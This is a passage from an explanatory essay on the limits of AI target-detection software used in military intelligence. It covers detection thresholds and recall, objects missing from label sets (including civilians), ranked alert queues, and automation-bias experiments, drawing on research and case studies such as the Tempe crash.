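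*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Maven, cites the book's finding that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson also told Bateman that in a 2025 demonstration, algorithms trained on images of Chinese warships recognised a Chinese destroyer only some of the time. No overall figure for the models the US used against Iran in 2026 appears to be public.

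None of these percentages comes with a false-alarm rate, so they can't show how well the software separates targets from everything else. Maven could have matched the soldiers' 84 percent by using a lower threshold, which would also have produced more false alarms. The drop from one place to another is more informative, particularly if the threshold stayed the same. It fits a general warning from Swets and colleagues that a statistical rule loses accuracy on cases unlike those used to build it.

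In the tile example, suppose snow lowers the average score of a target by one standard deviation and leaves the scores of empty tiles unchanged. At the threshold that gave 2,000 alerts, recall drops from 55 percent to 19 percent. The number of alerts hardly changes, because almost all of them were false alarms, so analysts can't tell from their workload that the system is missing more targets.

Clutter in one area can also lower recall elsewhere. Suppose half of the tiles show scrapyards and rooftops, which raise the average score of an empty tile there by one standard deviation, while target scores stay the same everywhere. If operators raise the threshold to keep the total at 2,000 alerts, about 96 percent of the alerts come from the cluttered half. Recall falls to 25 percent in both halves, including the open ground where nothing has changed.

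Operators could set a separate threshold for each kind of terrain. The cost rule favours this anyway, since targets are more common in some places than in others. But they would need labelled images from each setting to learn how targets and empty ground score there. Where snow or jungle makes the model worse at separating targets from background, retraining can restore that separation, but changing the threshold can't. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were poorly adapted to snow and tanks, Manson told Bateman. The team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find targets, though it still struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to the review of Manson's book.

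Miss rates also depend on how specific the question is. A detector might separate tanks from bare ground very well and still confuse a T-72 with a T-90, two Russian tanks of different generations. At a threshold that finds nearly all tanks, it may still miss many T-90s when an analyst asks for those alone. Pierson writes that "tank" is often enough for general analysis, but that the difference between the two models can matter for targeting, both legally and militarily.

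## Objects the classifier has no label for

Lowering the threshold cannot make a detector identify an object whose type is missing from its label set. In the earlier valley example, the software reported an improvised rocket launcher as a truck because its label set did not include launchers. It could also have treated the launcher as background and raised no alert. Both outcomes result from how a classifier turns its scores into probabilities.

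### How a launcher becomes a truck, or nothing

Many classifiers end with a formula called softmax. The network first gives the object a raw score for each label, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose the network gives the launcher these invented scores.

| Label | Raw score | Probability without a background label | Probability with a background label |
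|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Tank | 1 | 11% | 3% |
| Building | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| Background | 4 | – | 70% |

Without a background label, the classifier gives the launcher an 84 percent probability of being a truck. That figure means only that the launcher looks more like a truck than like a tank or a building. Raw scores of −5, −7 and −8 would give the same 84 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An object that resembles nothing on the list can therefore be labeled a truck with high confidence. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes".

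Many detectors add a background label for this reason, and engineers train it on patches such as grass and sky. In the last column, the background label gets 70 percent and the truck label drops to 26. That is below the alert threshold of 0.5, so the system raises no alert and discards the image of the launcher.

Training images also contain objects that a detector has no label for. Because these objects are left unlabelled, the detector tends to learn to treat them as background, as Joseph (2021) explains in *Towards Open World Object Detection*. Some detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that may hold an object and then labelling them. Inkawhich (2024) notes in *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* that an unfamiliar object may never reach the labelling stage, because the first stage does not propose it with enough confidence.

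### Closed and open sets

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave this problem its standard definitions. In closed-set recognition, training covers every type of object that will appear in testing. In open-set recognition, new types can appear later, so the classifier must be able to label an object "unknown".

Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs. It draws a boundary between the dogs and the other animals, but nothing limits how far the dog side extends. A raccoon that falls on that side is labeled a dog, however little it resembles the dogs in the training images. They call the region far from all training examples "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there.

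They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × types in training / (types in testing + types to be identified))

If a detector has 60 labels and is shown only those 60 types of object, its openness is zero. With 600 types, openness is 57 percent, and with 6,000 it is 86 percent. The formula uses the number of types but not how often each one appears or how much it matters.

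Standard tests of detectors reveal little about how they handle objects they have no label for. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) tested detectors trained on the 20 everyday classes of a standard photo collection on objects outside those classes, including elephants, clocks and wrenches. One widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, labelled unlisted objects "cow" with a score of 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93. Detectors with a background label did better than the other designs, but the researchers concluded that standard tests overestimate how well all of them would do in the real world. They argue that a background label can't solve the problem because no training set can include examples of everything that isn't on the list.

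Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, counted how often detectors gave unlisted objects a listed name. On photographs that added 20 unlisted types to the same 20 classes, Faster R-CNN did so 15,118 times, and the team's own detector, which has an "unknown" label, did so 11,286 times. Raising the score threshold alone reduced Faster R-CNN's count to 11,941, but a higher threshold removes unlisted objects from the output without identifying them.

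Detectors can also ignore unlisted objects altogether, which a count of wrong names doesn't measure. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *FindMeIfYouCan*. In one widely used set of test images, up to 59 percent of the pictures produced no detection, so earlier studies had scored their methods only on the rest. On a corrected set, methods for spotting unknowns found about 14 percent of unlisted objects that resembled listed ones, such as a zebra when the list includes horses. Most methods found about 3 percent of the least similar objects, and the best found about 9 percent. However, the similar objects were also more likely to get a wrong name.

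These were everyday photographs, and the percentages may not carry over to images taken from above, but both kinds of error do. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft in overhead radar images, describes ordinary detectors overlooking unfamiliar aircraft or assigning them to known types. If resemblance to a known type again affects which error occurs, an improvised launcher on a lorry will probably reach the analyst labelled as a truck, and an object unlike anything on the classifier's list will probably not reach the analyst at all.

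### What real label sets contain

The most detailed public example is xView, a collection of satellite images that the Pentagon's innovation unit and the NGA assembled to encourage work on national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). It contains about a million labelled objects. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) explain in *xView* that they cut a wide range of categories to 60. Most belong to seven groups: fixed-wing aircraft, passenger vehicles, trucks, railway vehicles, engineering vehicles, maritime vessels and buildings. The list covers commerce in detail, with separate classes for cargo trucks, utility trucks, oil tankers, excavators and storage tanks, but it has no class for armoured tanks, people, ambulances, schools or hospitals.

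Even listed objects can end up as background. The annotators skipped anything less than about 20 percent visible, and a batch of images could pass the final check with 5 percent of its objects unlabelled. Detectors can also miss objects that have a label. The first detectors that Lam and colleagues trained scored below 1 percent on both "pickup truck" and "hut/tent", although each class had more than 1,000 examples. "Hut/tent" is the class most likely to cover a displaced family's shelter. Detectors have improved since 2018, but researchers still use xView. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same imbalance, with hundreds of thousands of examples in the largest classes and fewer than 1,000 in the smallest.

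Much less is public about Maven. No full list of its 38 planned classes, or of any later ones, appears to be available, so outsiders can't tell whether the classes have ever included ambulances.

Any list of labels goes out of date. Pierson writes that labels precise enough for targeting need constant updates as enemies change their equipment and camouflage. Secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval processes keep models unchanged while conditions change.

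### Missing threats and missing civilians

Some objects the classifier has no label for are threats, such as a launcher built from farm machinery, a truck with home-made armour or a new type of drone, and analysts may never see them. An inflatable decoy may instead get a high score as a launcher, because the classifier has no label for a fake one. The analyst at least sees the decoy and can question it.

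Other unlisted objects are people and places that the law protects from attack. Suppose a launcher stands beside a school where displaced families are sleeping, with an ambulance in the yard. The detector has labels for launchers, trucks and buildings. It marks the launcher correctly, labels the school "building" and the ambulance "truck", and marks no people, because they are indoors. Its performance is perfect by the usual measures, since it found every listed object and gave each one a correct but general label. But the commander sees evidence for an attack and is missing the evidence against it, which the law of war requires an attacker to consider.

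When the classifier has no label for a threat, the immediate effect is usually that nobody fires at it, though soldiers can die as a result. Having no label for civilians can remove the reason not to fire. Adding more weapons to the list does not supply the missing civilian label, and may make the problem worse by producing more targets without more information about who is near them.

There are other safeguards besides the detector. Armed forces keep lists of protected sites, and an analyst who looks at the whole image may notice a playground. But a list of fixed sites does not include an ambulance that arrived an hour ago or a family that moved into a barn last night. And if the display shows only a cut-out patch around the launcher, the playground may lie outside it.

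### The Tempe crash

In a civilian example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report* reconstructs second by second how the car's software classified her.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, and over the next three seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". The label then changed to "bicycle", to "other" and, 1.2 seconds before impact, back to "bicycle".

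The software used the labels to predict how objects would move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. By the time it predicted a collision, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits.

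Fortune (2019) quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report says the software might still have predicted the pedestrian's path if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The board named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The classification scheme was therefore one cause among several. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

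The sensors detected the woman in time, and the software had a label for objects it did not recognise. This did not protect her because the designers had set the software to treat unknown objects as stationary.

### Unknown labels, anomalies and changes

A military detector with an "unknown" label would need a better rule for handling the objects given that label. Someone would have to receive those alerts and have time to open them.

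The simplest method is to apply the "unknown" label whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Boult explains in *Learning and the Unknown* that this falls short because "uncertain is not unknown", and an unfamiliar object can get a very confident score. A later layer can do better by examining the network's internal activity. OpenMax, which Bendale (2016) introduced in *Towards Open Set*, uses that activity to estimate the probability that an object belongs to no known type.

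Anomaly detection works similarly, by flagging whatever differs most from the training examples. In Montoya and colleagues' tests, the methods that found 9 percent of the least similar objects instead of 3 percent used this kind of internal information. But they examined only regions that the detector had already marked as a possible listed object, so they could not recover anything it had missed. Lowering the detector's threshold gives them more regions to examine but, as usual, also produces more false alarms. There may be many of these over a real landscape, where most unusual things are harmless.

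Change detection software doesn't need to identify an object to flag it. It compares a new image with an earlier one of the same place and marks the differences, so an unfamiliar launcher that appears in an empty field stands out. Pierson considers the technique mature and useful for wide areas. It is probably the best available way to find weapons the classifier has no label for, but it helps civilians much less, because it doesn't flag a school that was in the earlier image or a family that was already inside.

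### Asking for anything in words

Open-vocabulary detectors appear to do away with the label set. They learn from pictures paired with text, so they can compare part of an image with a phrase the user types. An analyst could search for "truck with rocket tubes" without waiting for anyone to label examples and retrain a model. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can also answer questions about a scene.

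These models improve on a fixed list of labels. An analyst can search for a new weapon the day it appears, and can run the same query over stored images from the week before. It is harder to say how many unlisted objects the models would find in military imagery. In 2025 Montoya and colleagues knew of no method that used vision-language models for the task they were testing, and the low percentages they reported come from older kinds of detector.

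Even a model that recognised everything would need someone to tell it what to report. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that a detector has to know what to detect, which conflicts with the aim of finding the unknown. The paper proposes searching for unfamiliar members of a broad, familiar category, such as any animal or any vehicle. That would catch the improvised launcher, but it would miss people sheltering under a tarpaulin unless somebody had also chosen a category that includes them.

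The query, rather than the label set, therefore determines which objects analysts miss, much as the choice of selectors did in signals intelligence. An analyst assigned to find launchers will type "launcher". Asking for "anything important" leaves the choice to the model, and asking it to describe everything produces a lot of text that someone must then filter.

The move still makes it easy to add a useful safeguard. Every search for a target could automatically run a second set of queries for ambulances, tents, playgrounds and people nearby. Commanders would have to require this, because the analyst's own task gives little reason to run those queries. The queries would also miss anything the image doesn't show. At xView's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a person seen from above covers only a few pixels, and a school full of sleeping families can look the same as an empty one.

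## Ranked alert queues and limited review time

An object that has a label and scores above the threshold becomes an alert, but an analyst still has to open it. In the tile example, the detector raises 2,000 alerts, about 55 of them for real targets. Suppose the analyst has time to open only 500. If the software shows the highest scores first, those 500 include about 38 targets. The other 17 are among the 1,500 alerts that nobody opens, and another 45 are among the discards, so the analyst misses 62 of the 100 targets.

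The last alert the analyst opens scores 3.3 standard deviations above the average empty tile, so the effective threshold for that shift is 3.3 rather than the official 2.9. Unlike with a discard, the system has a record of flagging an unread alert, so someone could go back to it, though probably nobody will if the next shift starts with 2,000 new alerts.

Ranking still helps a great deal. If the same 2,000 alerts arrived in random order, the first 500 would include only about 14 targets.

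### How people read a ranked list

Some of the best evidence on how position affects attention comes from studies of web search. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. They looked much less at results below about the sixth, because only five or six fitted on the screen. Once students scrolled, rank made less difference to where they looked.

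The researchers then secretly changed the order of the results for a second, smaller group of students, none of whom suspected any manipulation (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*). Some students saw Google's top two results swapped. When the result that independent judges preferred came first, these students clicked only that one 15 times and only the worse one once. When the better result came second, they clicked only that one 7 times and only the worse one 10 times. Other students saw the whole page in reverse order. They looked further down the list, but the results they clicked were still less relevant on average.

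A result's position therefore affected both whether the students looked at it and whether they chose it once they had seen it. The samples were small, though, and the students needed only one good answer, while an analyst is supposed to find every target.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of how position affects clicks. A "cascade" model best explained clicks on the early results. In this model, people read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result. The chance that they examine an item is the product of their chances of continuing past each item above it:

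chance of examining item i = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the chance that the reader stops at a given item. This table uses invented values.

| Position | Chance of stopping here | Chance of examining this item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | – | 22% |

The fifth item's chance depends on its rank and on which items are above it. If the first item moved to the bottom, the fifth would move up only one place, but its chance would double to 43 percent.

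Analysts keep working after they find a target, but confirming and reporting a real one takes time. The formula still works if s is the chance that an alert uses up the rest of the shift. If s is 0.2 percent for every alert, the analyst has only a 37 percent chance of reaching the 500th. An analyst who works on a good alert near the top may therefore never open another good one lower down.

The formula also assumes that items appear in a list. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks*, warn that models that assume a fixed reading order hardly generalise to modern interfaces. A map or a grid of image tiles has no obvious first item, so it may be harder to predict which parts people overlook.

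### Queues that never empty

Companies run security operations centres to watch for attacks on their computer networks. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier research in which large organisations faced up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51 percent of them. Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026). At that pace, 232 incidents would take five to ten people a full eight-hour shift.

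Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The rate is 75 percent in the tile example. Their survey describes analysts coping with overload by suppressing whole groups of alerts or skimming by severity label. Few of the studies they reviewed had tested their methods in working security operations centres.

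Hospitals measure the effects of reordering better because they record how long each image waits. Reordering doesn't make anyone read faster, so it can shorten one patient's wait only by lengthening another's. Suppose a radiologist takes 30 minutes per image on average and is busy 80 percent of the time. With no ranking, the average wait is 120 minutes. Under the queueing formulas in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), if software moves a fifth of the images to the front, those images wait an average of 29 minutes and the rest wait 143, which leaves the overall average at 120.

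The gap in waiting time widens as the radiologist gets busier. When the radiologist is busy 99 percent of the time, flagged images wait 37 minutes and the others almost 62 hours. If images arrive faster than the radiologist can read them, the wait for unflagged images grows without limit. An analyst who receives 2,000 alerts for every 500 they open is far past that point.

Triage software can make patients wait longer if they have a condition it isn't designed to detect, because it moves other patients ahead of them. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a clinic with software for strokes caused by a blocked artery but none for a type of bleeding around the brain. At the setting that saved stroke patients the most time, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software raised many more false alarms, the delay grew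 to about 50 minutes. In an earlier model from the same agency, described in Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, triage saved the most time in busy, short-staffed clinics.

Results from real hospitals can be hard to interpret. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then again in an order set by software. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. But the software also helped write the reports in the second session. Reordering alone can't explain the drop, because the time for normal X-rays fell by 89 percent even though the software ranked them last.

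Software can also move up cases that people have ranked too low. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* describes a simulation with 848 biopsies from Wales. The software moved all six cancers in the routine queue to the front. The median wait in that queue was as long as 26 working days at one site.

None of these studies involved military analysts. Analysts who receive more alerts than they can review will still have to leave some unreviewed, but the effect of an alert's position in the queue may be larger or smaller for them than in the studies. Outsiders also don't know how Maven orders its alerts.

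### What a ranking score mixes

Confidence alone is a poor guide to which alert to open first. A military ranking score might also include how dangerous the object is, how recent the image is and what the commander has asked for. Suppose the software multiplies confidence by importance. A truck with a confidence of 0.94 and an importance of 1 scores 0.94. A possible launcher with a confidence of 0.30 and an importance of 10 scores 3.0 and is ranked first. If the score also halves every hour, a two-hour-old launcher image drops to 0.75, below the 0.94 for a truck photographed just now. The two importance values and the halving time are judgements about what matters, and the analyst may see only the resulting order.

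Ranking by confidence alone tends to favour common objects, because detectors usually have more examples of them to learn from. If a queue holds 600 truck alerts with confidence above 0.9 and 12 launcher alerts between 0.3 and 0.6, an analyst who opens the first 500 sees only trucks, although the software flagged every launcher. Weighting launchers four times as heavily as trucks would put all 12 at the top. It would not help the analyst find the improvised launcher in the valley example, because the software labelled it a truck. That alert would get a truck's weight and would now rank behind the 12 launcher alerts as well.

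Freitas and colleagues describe how their software orders the incident queue in Microsoft Defender, a security product. To score an incident, the software splits it into components, such as the rule that raised the alert, the attack technique and whether an important computer is involved. A component that appears in n of the last N incidents gets a weight of log((N + 1) / (n + 1)), so rare components count for more. In a million incidents, a component seen 100,000 times has a weight of 2.3 and one seen 100 times has a weight of 9.2. Each repeat of a component adds less to the score than the one before.

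A component the software has never seen does not affect an incident's ranking until the next daily training. This keeps meaningless new data from pushing an incident to the top, but it also delays the effect of new signs of an attack.

Rare signs can also be unimportant, so Microsoft's security researchers multiply the weights by 0.1 to 2, mostly to rank noisy alerts lower. To test the ranking, experts read the full queues of 1,000 organisations and chose the incidents to investigate first, without seeing the software's order. On average, the software's top ten included 9.3 of the experts' top ten, or 7.9 without the researchers' multipliers. Sorting by severity put 5.2 of the experts' choices in the top ten, sorting by time 1.4, and a random order about 1. The test measures agreement with experts, and security researchers helped design the ranking, so some of the agreement may reflect shared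 opinions about what matters.

The poor result for sorting by time matters because time is an obvious way to break ties. Suppose 800 alerts are all marked "high" and the analyst can open 500. The tie-breaking rule then determines which 300 stay unopened. If newer alerts go first, those from the start of the night go to the bottom of the queue, whatever they show.

In about 354,000 sessions, Microsoft's customers kept the default order 97.4 percent of the time. They may have found it useful, but they might also have kept a worse one. Customers also opened details more often for incidents that the new ranking put in the top ten but a ranking by severity would not have. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that those incidents were also in more prominent positions. The swapped search results show why such clicks are weak evidence that a ranking is right.

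### What the remedies cost

In the tile example, the last 50 of the analyst's 500 places contain only about 1.2 targets, so using those places for something else loses few targets. The table shows the average number of targets lost per shift, compared with the 38 found by opening the top 500.

| Change | Cost in targets found |
|---|---|
| Fill 50 places at random from the rest of the queue | 0.6 |
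| Fill 50 places with a block of lower alerts that changes each shift | 0.6 |
| Start each shift at a different quarter of the queue | 24 |
| Reserve 50 places for a rare type of object | At most 1.2 |
| Always open overdue alerts first | 24 in the long run |
| Show what is unread, taking as long as five alerts | 0.1 |

When some review places go to randomly chosen low-ranked alerts, each of those alerts has only about a 3 percent chance of being opened. Random selection is mainly useful for learning, over many shifts, how many targets the lower part of the queue contains. Reviewing a different block of the lower ranks each shift takes the same review time and covers them all in 31 shifts, though an enemy who learned the schedule could exploit it. Rotating the whole queue gives every alert an equal chance of being opened but loses the benefit of ranking.

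A quota for a rare type of target helps analysts find more targets than it causes them to miss if more than about one in 40 alerts of that type is real. Below that rate, the quota can still be worthwhile if the type is dangerous enough. But the quota depends on the software's labels, so it doesn't help analysts find a target that the software has mislabeled.

Ageing rules move an alert to the front once it has waited too long. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested one in a simulation of about a million X-rays at a Hamburg hospital and measured reporting times for patients with a collapsed lung.

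| Order | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Ranked by software | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| Ranked, with a waiting limit | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |

Ranking halved the average wait but lengthened the longest one, because the software missed some collapsed lungs and sent those images to the back of the queue. Making the software more sensitive raised the longest wait further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because the cases it still missed were now behind many more false alarms. The waiting limit undid most of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average.

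However, the simulated radiologists cleared their list every day. An analyst who leaves 1,500 alerts unread each shift would soon have more overdue alerts than they could review in a shift. They would then review the oldest alerts first and find about 14 targets a shift, all of them out of date. With this backlog, an ageing rule needs a cap, such as 50 overdue alerts a shift, and most old alerts will still go unread.

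Showing which alerts remain unopened helps analysts report accurately. An analyst who has opened 500 alerts, all for trucks, might tell a commander that there was no sign of launchers. If the screen showed that 12 launcher alerts were still unopened, the analyst would avoid that mistake, and the commander would have a reason to have someone open them.

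## What analysts overlook when software cues them

Analysts can still find a target that the software left unmarked, as long as they receive the frame it appears in. Suppose an analyst opens an alert for a truck, and the software has drawn a box around the truck but not around an improvised launcher 200 metres away in the same image. The box gives the analyst a reason to look at the truck instead of the launcher.

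Cueing means that software marks a place or item for a person to look at. Whether it helps depends largely on how often people find what it leaves unmarked. Let c be the share of targets that the software marks, m the chance that an analyst confirms a marked target, and u the chance that they find an unmarked one:

share of targets found = c × m + (1 − c) × u

In the earlier example, the software marked 80 percent of the targets and the analyst confirmed 90 percent of those. The analyst never saw the other tiles, so u was zero and the total was 72 percent. If the analyst had seen every tile and found 40 percent of the unmarked targets, the total would have risen to 80 percent.

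If the same analyst would find 60 percent of the targets in the same tiles without any marks, cueing raises the total to 80 percent but lowers the share found among unmarked targets to 40 percent. The software never marks a type of object it has no label for, so c is zero for that type and cueing can only lower the share found. These figures are invented, but experiments have measured both the gain and the loss.

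### Omission and commission errors

The best-known experiment comes from aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person fails to notice or act on something because the software did not point to it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Overlooking the unmarked launcher is an omission error, and accepting a box labelled "tank" around a tractor is a commission error. Researchers call the tendency to rely too heavily on software in these ways automation bias.

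Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving circle while watching gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

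| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 occasions when the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses on all 100 occasions | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall, increasing correct responses by about 11 where it worked and reducing them by about six where it failed. But the unannounced events were easy to see, since students without the aid caught 97 percent of them, and students with the aid missed more than 13 times as many as those without it.

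Professional pilots also make commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Marked targets in drone and radar imagery

Unlike someone monitoring a gauge, an analyst has to search a landscape. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted an uncrewed aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were reliable either always or 75 percent of the time. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that marks helped people detect expected targets but drew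 attention away from unexpected ones. When the marks were only partly reliable, people more often noticed an unexpected target shown together with a marked object.

When software marks a launcher, a military analyst might miss an unexpected object beside it, such as a second weapon or a playground. More accurate marks could make the analyst less likely to notice the playground.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an earlier US Air Force experiment with marks on radar images. Twelve observers viewed 180 images with four boxes on each, and the same images without boxes. They had to locate the missile launcher in each image, which also contained two support vehicles. On average, the boxes made observers more confident but not faster or more accurate. When all four boxes were false alarms, observers did worse than with no boxes. Since every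 image contained a launcher, the experiment could not show whether an absence of boxes leads people to decide that an image is empty.

Not every experiment with soldiers has found that marks narrow attention. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 active-duty US soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and judged from camouflage whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The headset marked the approaching soldier with a yellow box or a soft glow, or left the soldier unmarked. Participants reported 87.5 percent of the civilians overall, and the marks made no notable difference to that rate.

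The task may have been too easy to reveal an effect. The civilian moved, could appear in only four windows, and appeared in about 80 percent of trials, so participants had good reason to keep checking. The software also falsely marked some civilians in the street, but it never missed the approaching soldier, the main target, in any trial that used marks. The result suggests that people can watch for a second kind of object when they know to expect it. It is weak evidence about an analyst looking at the thousandth frame, with no reason to expect a launcher outside the box.

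### Cancers the software did not flag

Mammography resembles image analysis more closely, because its readers search cluttered pictures for rare objects. By 2004, Alberdi and colleagues were studying how incorrect software output affects these readers. According to *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), later laboratory work found that people miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them, or marks the wrong place, than when they have no software. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked eye movements to study how marks interfere with search. The Army researchers who ran the headset experiment cite that work among studies in which marks drew attention away from other parts of an image or led people to stop searching too soon.

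Patterson and Kunar tested whether the problem disappears if nothing is drawn on the image. They trained 152 students, in four groups, to recognise a cancer. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer that the researchers had added digitally. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, each with only a text message beside the picture.

| Group | Message when flagged | Message when not flagged |
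|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Overall, students missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. The gap was wider in the groups that saw a message on every image, so an explicit all-clear seems to be worse than no message. Group 1 missed the fewest cancers in total. Group 2, however, missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

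Students treated flagged and unflagged images differently, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the missed cancers they would have found on their own, because no group read the images without software.

Experienced readers show a much larger gap, though the comparison is less fair. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight trained readers examine old screening mammograms and note any abnormalities before seeing the software's marks. The readers recommended further tests for 82 percent of the women whose cancer the software had marked, but for only 15 percent of those whose cancer it had not.

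Most of that gap may reflect how visible the cancers were. The software had marked 94 percent of the cancers that doctors found at the original screening, but only 17 percent of those found later. Some of the later cancers probably left little or no trace on the original film, so neither software nor a person could have found them. To measure the effect of the marks, researchers have to show people equally difficult targets with and without marks.

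### Cadets who ignore correct advice

People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, looked for both tendencies in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public in nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

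Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates estimated from a statistical model were about 8 and 18 percent.

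Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in practice, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the two groups differ in other ways too.

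The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, where "rejecting" meant not switching to the recommended answer. The number of rounds analyzed is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included. If so, people who had already chosen the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting the advice, and the true rate of aversion would be much lower. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

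The task also involved no search. Each participant saw one aircraft, classified it, and could revise the answer only after receiving advice. The researchers note that this design cannot detect omission errors. A cadet who is good at rejecting a false "enemy" label might still overlook an aircraft that the software never marked.

### Attention, early stopping and sensible reliance

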